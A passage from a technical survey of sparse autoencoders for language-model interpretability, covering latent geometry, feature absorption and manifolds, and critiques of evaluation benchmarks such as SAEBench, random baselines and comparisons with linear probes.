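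In some SAEs, a single ReLU latent identified a cluster at the edge of the data with an F1 of 1. In a ReLU SAE with an average of nine active latents, however, the best single latent scored 0.475 for the same cluster, and three together scored 0.996. A concept may therefore need several latents because the dictionary lacks one with its boundary in the right place, even if the concept is not surrounded by other data.

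The clusters in another synthetic dataset overlapped, so no convex region could separate them perfectly. The best trained ReLU SAE had an error of 0.0235 and did not improve with more than three or four latents, even though better regions existed. Hyperplanes that the researchers constructed directly had an error of 0.0142, close to the theoretical minimum.

Their tests on real data used ten classes of photographs and five classes of sentences from Yelp reviews, sorted by star rating. The SAEs were trained on vectors from an image model and a text-embedding model, not on a language model's residual stream. Of the 15 concepts, 13 had their best ReLU score with several latents. Five latents raised the F1 for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768, but three latents raised the F1 for one-star sentences from 0.541 to only 0.590. The Yelp labels are noisy because each sentence has the rating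 of the whole review it came from.

Adding latents eventually lowers the score. Each new latent can exclude unwanted points, but it also excludes any part of the concept for which it is off. In very sparse SAEs, different latents tend to cover different parts of a concept, so even a second latent can lower the score. In denser SAEs, the latents are broader, and it takes more of them to narrow the region.

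With TopK, however, a single latent gave the best score of all for 12 of the 15 concepts. The scores of competing latents add boundaries to a TopK latent's region, so the latent can look like a simple detector even though its activation depends on many others.

Groups of latents can have meanings of their own in a language model too. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of latents in Gemma-2-2B SAEs that were on together much more often than chance, and had a language model describe the tokens each pair shared. For 31% of the pairs, the description identified the shared tokens with an F1 above 0.7. In one pair, one latent responded to ancient peoples and places and the other to words for "outdated", and both were on for words such as "fossil" and "antiquity". In another, one latent responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs for sorting, and both were on for verbs such as "insert" and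 "delete". Six of the 120 overlaps had no describable pattern, even though some of those pairs were on together 18 times as often as chance.

### Clusters that standard encoders miss

Hindupur and colleagues tested single latents on clusters in a plane at different distances from the origin. A straight line could separate each far cluster from the rest, but not the near ones. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a far cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for a near one at any sparsity tested. TopK latents scored about the same on both, but not very well. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that several ReLU latents together might still have isolated the near cluster, so the failure is in single latents and not necessarily in the dictionary.

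TopK SAEs have a different weakness, which is that one value of k doesn't suit clusters of different dimensions. In a second experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. The reconstruction error of a TopK SAE fell below 20% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. A group of k decoder directions spans at most k dimensions, so a small k leaves out part of a high-dimensional cluster. A large k avoids this but allows more latents than a low-dimensional cluster needs. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the clusters with more dimensions, and their error stayed below 20% for nearly all the clusters.

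Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, to deal with both problems. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, instead of an encoder row. The latent's score is minus the squared distance from x to the prototype, times a constant. Sparsemax then subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the activations add up to 1. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.3 and 2, and the constant is 1, the amount to subtract is −0.7 and the activations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The number of active latents can vary between vectors.

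A SpaDE latent can have a small region around its prototype, and the best latents reached an F1 of 1 for both the near and the far clusters. The best latents also reached an F1 of 1 for parts of speech in a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial grammar. On vectors from the image model DINOv2, SpaDE had the most selective latents for all ten classes of photographs, with an F1 of 1 for a few classes.

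These tests suit SpaDE because their concepts form clusters and each point belongs to only one. A residual-stream vector usually carries many features at once, so two tokens that share one feature can be far apart because they differ in others. Distance to a prototype may then be a poor guide to whether the feature is present. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on mutually exclusive concepts and that SpaDE latents can become too specialised. They present SpaDE as an example of fitting the encoder to the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

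### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, they often find several specific latents in place of one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. The broad latent's region is roughly the union of the specific latents' regions. These overlap very little, because heavy overlap would mean that many inputs turn on several latents at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

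In feature absorption, a latent that seems to stand for a general concept, such as words that start with "s", is off for some cases of a more specific concept within it, such as the word "short". Another latent is on in those cases instead.

This arrangement can lower the training loss. Suppose that "starts with s" and "short" have orthogonal directions p and q, each of length one, and that the vector for the word "short" is p + q. With one latent for each direction, two latents are on and their activations add up to 2. If the second latent's decoder direction points along p + q instead, that latent alone can reconstruct the vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both an L1 and an L0 penalty are then lower, provided that the first latent stays off.

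A tilted boundary can keep the first latent off for "short". With the encoder row p − q and no bias, the latent scores 1 on an s-word without the extra direction q and 0 on "short", so its half-space includes other words that start with "s" but excludes "short". Anyone who reads its strongest examples will probably label it "starts with s" and not notice that "short" is missing.

In this example, the first latent's encoder row is exactly orthogonal to p + q. Zhang and colleagues found that the encoder rows of general and specific latents were nearly orthogonal in real SAEs, but this is weak support because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal in thousands of dimensions.

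A general TopK latent can miss part of its concept without any tilt, because higher-scoring latents can outrank it.

### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Zhang and colleagues examined absorption with a task that David Chanin and colleagues had used to study it. They took the 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that contain only English letters and placed each one after two examples of the form "tartan has the first letter: T". They recorded the residual stream after layer 12 at the token itself. Then they looked for the 26 first letters in 36 SAEs, half ReLU and half TopK, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents.

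A letter's node is the region of the latent that was on for the fewest tokens overall, among latents that were on for at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The node matched the letter if at least 70% of the node's tokens started with it. This happened in only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter (9% for TopK and 2% for ReLU). Choosing the latent with the best F1 instead also gave 5%.

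In another 55% of cases, the node contained almost all of the letter's tokens but was typically 2.7 times as large as that set. The node for "b" also included getBean and listBox. Many of the extra tokens had the letter second, so "the letter near the start" describes these latents better. In most of the remaining cases, the node also covered another letter, or no suitable latent covered the letter.

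The geometry of the activations is probably not the main obstacle. A linear classifier trained on the same vectors identified the first letter with 95.8% accuracy, so the information was in a form close to what single half-spaces can separate. But the classifier was trained with labels, while an SAE's training loss rewards only sparse reconstruction. If "the letter near the start" improves sparse reconstruction more than "the first letter" does, training has no reason to move the boundary towards the human concept.

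A good score on a small test can hide the mismatch. A written rule for the "b" node scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The small test used fixed numbers of tokens from each group instead of matching their true proportions, so being too broad barely lowered the rule's score.

Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 of the SAEs, and none had its region mostly inside the general latent's region, although absorption is usually described as a specific latent inside the general one taking over some of its tokens. This is partly a matter of definition, because an absorbing latent must be on for some tokens where the general latent is off. A more informative finding is that about half of the absorbing latents' tokens did not start with the letter.

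In one TopK SAE, for example, the general latent for "s" missed 682 test tokens, and a single other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent responded to the fragment "st" even in tokens that don't start with "s", such as "estanding", so it did not represent a subset of s-words. In other cases, the absorption was spread over many latents, each accounting for about 1% of the general latent's misses. These latents were mostly for particular words or stems, often along with their translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Absorption can therefore come from overlapping concepts as well as from a hierarchy in which one concept contains another.

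Absorption is much more common when fewer latents are active. In the widest TopK SAEs with 20 to 40 active latents, it affected 22–32% of the tokens whose first letter the classifier got right, but no TopK SAE with 160 or more active latents exceeded 2.4%. In the widest SAEs, when a specific latent was active, the general latent was also active in 41% of cases with 40 active latents, 91% with 160 and 99% with 640.

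The last figure is less of an improvement than it seems. With 640 active latents, the general latent for a letter was active on at least half the tokens of nearly nine letters on average. It no longer missed the specific cases, but it was also no longer a good indicator of that letter. A claim that an SAE's latents do or do not form a hierarchy therefore means little unless it includes the SAE's L0.

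### Curved features and tiling

The values of some features vary along a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. For instance, the days of the week can lie in order around a circle. A position on the circle takes two coordinates to describe, so no single direction can describe it.

Half-spaces can still separate useful parts of a circle. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. A latent whose encoder row has length 1 and points at Wednesday has a score of 1 + b for Wednesday and about 0.62 + b for Tuesday and Thursday, where b is its bias. A bias of −0.7 therefore turns it on only for Wednesday, and seven such latents cover the week. One latent can also capture any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend. Capturing Monday, Wednesday and Friday together takes three latents,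 one to exclude Tuesday, one to exclude Thursday and one to exclude the weekend.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle. Each latent was active on part of the circle, and together the latents covered it, an arrangement known as tiling. Adding latents kept reducing the loss slowly, and this could continue for dozens of latents before the improvement stopped.

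More tiles help because they reduce the L1 penalty. With four decoder directions at right angles, a point halfway between two of them needs activations that add up to 1.41 for an exact reconstruction. With eight equally spaced directions the worst total is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. The total is lowest when a latent points straight at the data, so each extra latent reduces it a little, but by less and less.

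An SAE can reduce its loss slightly by assigning more latents to a common manifold, which could prevent it from learning rarer features. Michaud and colleagues modelled training as a choice of how many latents to assign to each feature. They assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)) and that the loss on a manifold with n latents falls as n^(−β). If β is greater than α, the number of features the SAE learns grows in proportion to its width. If β is smaller, common manifolds take a growing share of the latents. In one simulation where the most common feature was the only manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

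It is uncertain whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows the right values of α and β for a real model. In the toy experiments, when the points varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents early and did not tile the manifold. This is probably because each latent is active on a half-space, which covers a wider range of angles at larger radii. For example, a latent with an encoder row of length one and a bias of −0.9 is on within 26 degrees of its row at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5.

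There is evidence of tiling in a full-size language model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements of days, colours, years, ages and temperatures in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as a further dimension. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the model seems to use the arrangement of days.

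They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the same group is on at every point.
- In shattering, different latents are on in different parts of the manifold, with little overlap.
- In dilution, many latents overlap and partly duplicate each other, and no small group is enough to reconstruct the manifold.

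On artificial mixtures of known manifolds, TopK SAEs moved from shattering through capture to dilution as k increased. Bhalla and colleagues also trained five types of SAE on Llama, including ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK. They added latents one at a time and measured how well each group reconstructed a manifold. Reconstruction kept improving long after the number of latents passed the dimension of the subspace, which is what dilution would produce.

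Individual latents covered recognisable pieces of the manifolds. Many responded most strongly to one day of the week. On the manifold of years, most SAEs had some latents that peaked every ten years, following the last digit of the year, and others that indicated the decade. A label for one of these latents can be correct without showing that the model arranges the values along a curve. Two SAEs can also divide the same curve at different points, which makes their latents harder to compare.

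Latents that represent the same manifold are hard to group, because latents on opposite sides of a circle can have very different decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures on nine latents from three known manifolds. Similarity between decoder directions did not recover the three groups. Statistics on how the presence of one latent changes the probability of another worked much better, since latents for different parts of the same manifold rarely appear together. The same approach led them to a manifold they had not been looking for, related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They consider the approach a workaround, because latents that belong to several manifolds make the groups less distinct.

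This work does not settle Michaud and colleagues' question. The SAEs used more latents to represent the manifolds than seemed necessary, but we cannot infer from this how many rarer features they missed as a result.

### Half-spaces and unusual inputs

A half-space is unbounded, so a latent can stay on far beyond its training examples. If a latent is on for x₁ > 1 and all the training examples that activate it have x₁ between 1 and 3, it is still on at x₁ = 100, with an activation of 99. The training loss depends only on vectors in the training data, so training does not penalize the latent for being on in the empty space beyond them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a latent can separate a concept perfectly within the data and still have large empty areas in its region. SpaDE does not remove this problem, because its activations always add up to 1 and so at least one latent is on however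 far a vector is from every prototype.

An unusual vector is also likely to turn on more latents than a typical one. Suppose 50 of 65,536 ReLU latents are on, and a change to the input moves the vector in a direction unrelated to any of them. Some scores rise and others fall. At most 50 latents can turn off, but if just 0.1% of the others cross their boundaries, about 65 turn on. Lengthening a vector can also turn on latents with negative effective biases, but it can never turn them off.

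Suresh and colleagues observed an increase of this kind with typos. They trained a 25-million-parameter GPT-2 model on simple stories with almost no typos. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was split into tokens. They then put a single typo into a growing share of the words and used a ReLU SAE on the layer-6 residual stream to count the distinct latents that activated anywhere in the passage. With a typo in every word, the count was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

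The count also rose in Llama 3.1 8B when Suresh and colleagues added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Typos in 5% of the words lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. The researchers conclude that typos push activations away from the region the model learned in training, and that many of the extra latents are spurious.

Unbounded half-spaces would help explain this result, but the experiment does not test that explanation. The count covers a whole passage, so it can rise because the passage has become more varied, even if each token turns on no more latents than before. The model may also represent something real about a misspelled word, such as several words it could have been. The experiment used only ReLU SAEs, since a TopK SAE cannot turn on more than k latents for a token. On an unusual input, a TopK latent can still be on only because its score is among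 the k highest.

Requiring several latents to be on reduces false alarms. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial points outside the data and chose groups of latents partly by how well they excluded these points. The chosen regions contained 2.2% of the artificial points for the photographs and 0.6% for the Yelp sentences. But most of the points lay in random directions, so they were probably easier to exclude than realistic inputs that resemble a concept. Giving the artificial points more weight when choosing latents also raised the error on real photographs, from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for TopK SAEs.

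Regions that extend beyond the training data can also be useful. Zhang and colleagues removed all pictures of tench from an SAE's training data, then looked for latents that could still identify the fish. With ReLU SAEs, the best group of latents had an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.87 when training included tench. It rarely mistook another class for tench (precision 0.94) but missed about two in five of the tench pictures (recall 0.61). With TopK SAEs, a single latent had an F1 of 0.98 when training included tench, and the best combination had 0.80 when it didn't. The boundaries of latents learned from other classes happened to isolate part of a concept the SAE had never seen.

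## Tests of whether latents are interpretable and belong to the model

Suppose a researcher labels a latent "passages about food". The passages that activate it most strongly may well fit the label, but that doesn't show whether the label fits the rest of the activation region, including vectors just past the boundary, or whether the language model uses what the latent marks. Later layers can ignore the difference marked by an accurately labeled latent, and a latent can have a large effect on the output even if nobody can describe what activates it.

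### Automated interpretation

In automated interpretation, as in Gemma Scope 2, a language model writes and tests the descriptions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in five steps:

1. They picked 200 latents at random from each dictionary, leaving out dead ones.
2. For each latent, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly.
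3. GPT-4o-mini read these passages and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions".
4. They put together 100 test passages, of which 50 activate the latent at varying strengths and 50 are random passages that don't.
5. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini saw only the description and predicted which test passages activate the latent.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses a variant called fuzzing, in which some tokens in the test passages are marked and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the latent. An older method asks the judge to predict the strength of every activation, which is more informative but takes a lot of compute.

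A latent can score low because its description is poor, even when the latent itself is interpretable. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at latents in GPT-2 Small that respond almost entirely to one word, which should be the easiest to describe. The published automatic description contained that word for only 64% of them. Some of the other descriptions may still be right, since a description can identify a word without quoting it.

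### Strong and weak activations

For a ReLU latent, the 15 strongest passages are the points furthest inside the half-space, so they say little about where the half-space begins.

Suppose a latent's encoder row is the unit direction of feature A and its bias is −1. Feature B's direction has a dot product of 0.3 with that row. At strength 5, feature A gives an activation of 5 − 1 = 4 and feature B gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. If B occurs ten times as often as A, about ten in every eleven tokens that activate the latent contain B. But the passages with the highest activations all contain A, so a description based on them will mention only A.

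Test passages with weaker activations can expose this mistake. Korznikov and colleagues included them, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) did too. Korznikov and colleagues report an average score of 0.90 for ordinary BatchTopK latents, which suggests that descriptions based on the strongest passages also fit many weaker ones, but the descriptions could still fail near the boundary. A score of 0.90 means ten errors in 100 passages, and if all ten fall on the weakest active passages, the description fails for a fifth of the 50 active passages. Scoring each band of activation strength separately would show whether the errors are concentrated there.

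Testing a description on equal numbers of active and inactive passages also makes it look more precise than it is. Suppose a latent is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right about 90% of both active and inactive passages. In 100,000 ordinary passages, the judge would correctly label 90 as active and wrongly label 9,990 as active. The real error rate on inactive passages may be much lower, but a test with 50 of them can't distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from zero. The rule for the letter "b" in the previous section had a similar problem.

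Another way to test latents is to keep a word fixed and vary its meaning. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about teeth. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs. The test checks whether the most active latent at the word is the same in both sentences when the meaning is the same, and different when the meaning differs. On GPT-2 Small, ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although the two newer types were designed to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. SAEs in deeper layers distinguished different meanings better.

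This test uses only the most active latent. A latent for the word "space" in any sense could be the most active in both sentences while weaker latents separate the two meanings. The test would count that as a failure, though nothing is wrong with the latent.

### Random transformers

If automated interpretation measures what a language model has learned, scores should fall when the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, another kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest, and a third was the model before training. They also ran the trained model on noise, with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token.

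They then scored 100 latents from each SAE. For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance. The smallest models did show a gap between the trained and randomised versions, as Bricken and colleagues had found in their one-layer transformer.

The noise version suggests an explanation. A random transformer still gives each token a fixed vector, which the residual stream carries forward, so an SAE can learn a latent for one particular token. Such a latent is easy to describe, for example as "the word *river*", and the description is easy to check. When each occurrence of a token gets fresh noise instead of a fixed vector, a latent has no stable vector to respond to.

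Random layers can also preserve sparse structure in their input. If x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves z the same. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that a small random MLP can even make its input look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more in a transformer.

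Their own data show a difference between the trained and randomised models that the scores do not reflect. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose through the layers. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their latents still responded to one or a few tokens in later layers. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since a latent that responds equally to eight unrelated tokens also has 3 bits.

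Heap and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt that a high average score means the features were learned, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. Some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to a concept in several languages, which is much harder to explain by fixed token vectors.

### Ablation and steering

A random transformer makes no useful predictions, so its latents can have clear descriptions without contributing to any. To test whether a trained model uses a latent, researchers change the stream and observe the output. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, and steering adds more of its decoder direction:

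ablation: x → x − aᵢdᵢ

steering: x → x + αdᵢ, where the researcher chooses α

These interventions provide causal evidence, which a correlation can't. A latent may be active on every passage about food because food passages share some other property, or because the model represents food along a different, overlapping direction. If changing the activation only along the latent's direction changes the output, later layers must depend on something along that direction.

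If ablating a latent changes the model's output, the labelled feature need not be the cause. In superposition, subtracting one feature's direction also reduces the reading for any other feature whose direction has a positive dot product with it. An ablation that changes nothing is also ambiguous, because later layers may restore the missing information. In steering experiments, a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb the output, so the comparison should include random directions of the same length.

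Cho and colleagues ablated latents whose decoder directions were unusually close to the embedding of one token. They did this at every layer for seven combinations of model and SAE, 208 layers in all. In 178 of these layers, ablation significantly lowered the model's score for that token. Some of this effect is almost guaranteed, because the residual stream carries the decoder direction straight to the output, and Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens. Subtracting a vector that resembles a token's embedding will therefore lower that token's score unless later layers compensate.

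The effects were also often small. For content nouns, which made up about half the latents, the mean change in the token's logit was −0.063, which lowers the token's odds by about 6%. For numbers, it was −0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41%. The results also depended on the dictionary. With the LlamaScope SAEs, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank in 96–98% of cases, while latents from Gemma Scope and BatchTopK dictionaries were harder to replace. Cho and colleagues suspect that differences in how the SAEs were trained explain this.

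Jing Huang and colleagues' RAVEL test requires a more precise change. The researcher encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" and uses training to select which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. After the edit, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the second. Because training selects the latents, a good score shows that some combination of them can make this kind of edit, but not that each latent is a unit the model uses.

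### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder directions at their random starting values. The second, called "soft-frozen", let each direction move but kept its cosine with its starting value at 0.8 or above. The third kept the encoder rows random and trained only the thresholds and the decoder.

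| Dictionary | Variance explained (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | RAVEL score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also scored nearly as well as the trained one on automated interpretation (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

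The soft-frozen decoder supports that conclusion less strongly than some of the other baselines do, because it still has room to learn a great deal. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1 with a given feature. The soft-frozen decoder therefore tests whether directions must be accurate to be useful, more than it tests random directions.

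The encoder was also trained in both decoder baselines, so their activation regions were learned, and a latent's description depends on those regions. Only the frozen encoder has boundaries with random orientations. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 in automated interpretation, while the trained dictionary averaged 0.90. That is a high share for random half-spaces, but the test still distinguishes them from learned ones.

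Sparse probing barely distinguishes the trained dictionary from those with a frozen encoder or decoder. The test picks the latent that best separates examples of a known concept from other examples, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. At an L0 of 225, accuracy was 0.70 for the trained BatchTopK dictionary, 0.70 with a frozen decoder and 0.65 with a frozen encoder, where guessing gives 0.50. For many concepts, at least one of tens of thousands of random half-spaces will fit moderately well. Karvonen and colleagues also got 0.65 at this layer by probing coordinates of the residual stream directly.

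In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 feature directions, counting a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity was above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes at once) also recovered almost none, while TopK recovered 99.9%. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

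Good reconstruction clearly doesn't imply good recovery in this experiment, but recovery may be easier in a real residual stream. The number of dimensions needed is roughly k × ln(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the number active. For the experiment, this gives 20 × ln(160), or about 101, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available. For a million features with 100 active, it gives the earlier estimate of 920, well below the 4,096 dimensions a real stream might have. Recovery was still possible in the experiment, since TopK succeeded when the features had equal frequencies.

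Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of SAEs. They suggest requiring new designs to beat the frozen baselines by a clear margin.

### SAEBench and its audit

SAEBench combines eight tests: reconstruction, automated interpretation, sparse probing, RAVEL, absorption, the removal of dangerous biological knowledge from a model, and two tests of how ablation affects classifiers. Karvonen and colleagues ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven types.

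The SAEs with the best reconstructions were often not the best on other tests. At L0 values from 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight tests, although they reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Wider dictionaries generally had better reconstructions and latents that were easier to describe, but most types of SAE did worse on absorption and on isolating concepts as their dictionaries got wider. No single L0 was best on every test, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

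The two classifier tests measure how ablating latents affects classifiers that run on stored activations. The language model never runs on the altered activations, so these aren't causal tests of the model. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a classifier learns to predict profession from data in which profession and gender always go together. Researchers then ablate the latents most associated with gender and check whether the classifier gets better at predicting profession alone. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), they ablate the latents for one class and check whether only that class's classifier gets worse.

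In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who co-wrote SAEBench, audited six of its tests. He first scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
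| Sparse probing with 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. If the threshold for automated interpretation applies to other SAEs, the 0.02 gap between trained and soft-frozen dictionaries barely exceeds noise.

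Chanin also checked whether the tests measure SAE quality, using artificial data with known features. He compared the test scores of 35 trained SAEs with how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores tracked this match fairly well, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 for most tasks on features the SAEs could be expected to learn. For TPP with 10 latents, the correlation was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, and even with 10 latents, 11 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect one built from the true features. On real activations, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents fell during training. Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP.

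Small improvements are hard to detect even with the better tests. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation between runs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The other three were the combined RAVEL score and two versions of sparse probing with 113 datasets.

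The case for Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench is weaker than it first seemed because it rests partly on SCR and TPP, but they also led on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. Chanin's audit is limited too, because its tests of training progress used only one language model, and automated interpretation and RAVEL could not be run on artificial vectors.

### Comparison with linear probes

An SAE that scores well against other SAEs may still not be the best tool for a task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAEs with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The tasks included deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a headline appeared on the front page. The SAE method trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the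 two classes. The alternatives included nearest neighbours, a small neural network and logistic regression on the raw activation vector.

To make the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data, and they tested whether adding SAEs to the available methods improves results on new test data. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would be slightly worse than without SAEs. SAEs also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, logistic regression on raw activations did better than SAEs with mislabelled data and when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as when they were in a different language.

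As with the first letters in Gemma-2-2B, the linear probe has an advantage because labels guide its boundary. The SAE's encoder may also discard information that the task needs. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped that latents close to human concepts would make up for this when data was poor, but the latents did not.

Readable latents did help diagnose a classifier whose task was to recognise the phrase "living room". Its eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the classifier's score on altered texts by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In other cases, however, simple methods without SAEs gave similar insights into the data.

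Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found prompting and fine-tuning both better than SAE steering at making a model include a given concept in its answers. Peng and colleagues also say that such results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority in 2025. Chanin adds that the team had found that SAEs also did worse than other methods on a probing task relevant to safety.

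### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues reply that these comparisons all begin with a concept someone has already chosen. If a researcher wants to detect basketball players and has labelled examples, a linear probe is the natural tool. But a researcher who doesn't yet know which concept to look for can't find it with a probe. An SAE needs no labels to produce a list of candidate concepts, which the researcher can search for ones that answer a question.

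One of Peng and colleagues' examples is a study of which concepts in news headlines predict how many readers click. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. Another example is Anthropic's work on which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or plans a line of poetry. That work is only indirect support for the SAEs described here because it used transcoders, which predict a later layer's activity instead of reconstructing their own input. Peng and colleagues count transcoders as SAEs for convenience.

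The argument explains the pattern of results well, but the controls are still needed. When studying headlines, a researcher can check a proposed concept on new data, so it doesn't matter whether the latent that suggested it was an artefact. A claim about what a language model represents has no such independent check, so it needs interventions and a comparison with random baselines. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge some newer positive results on known concepts, especially where cost matters.

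Laboratories have continued to release SAEs despite the negative results. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 after its team had lowered the priority of SAE research, and Qwen-Scope followed in 2026. To repair the answer that drifted into Chinese, the Qwen Team used an SAE to find a candidate latent that nobody had specified in advance, then tested it with an intervention. A public release lets outsiders do such work, but it is not evidence that a laboratory relies on SAEs to decide whether a model is safe to deploy.

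## Comparing two dictionaries trained at the same layer

If we train an SAE twice on the same activations from different random starting weights, the order of the latents in each dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 6159 in one has no particular relation to latent 6159 in the other. To find out whether the two runs learned the same latents, researchers need a measure of similarity between latents and a rule for pairing them. Both choices can change the answer a great deal.

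### Measures of similarity

Each measure compares a different property of the two latents:

- The decoder cosine is the cosine of the angle between the decoder directions. It is 1 if both latents add the same direction to the reconstruction.
- The encoder cosine does the same for the encoder rows. It is 1 if the boundaries are parallel and face the same way, wherever they lie.
- Region overlap is the number of tokens on which both latents are on, divided by the number on which at least one is on.
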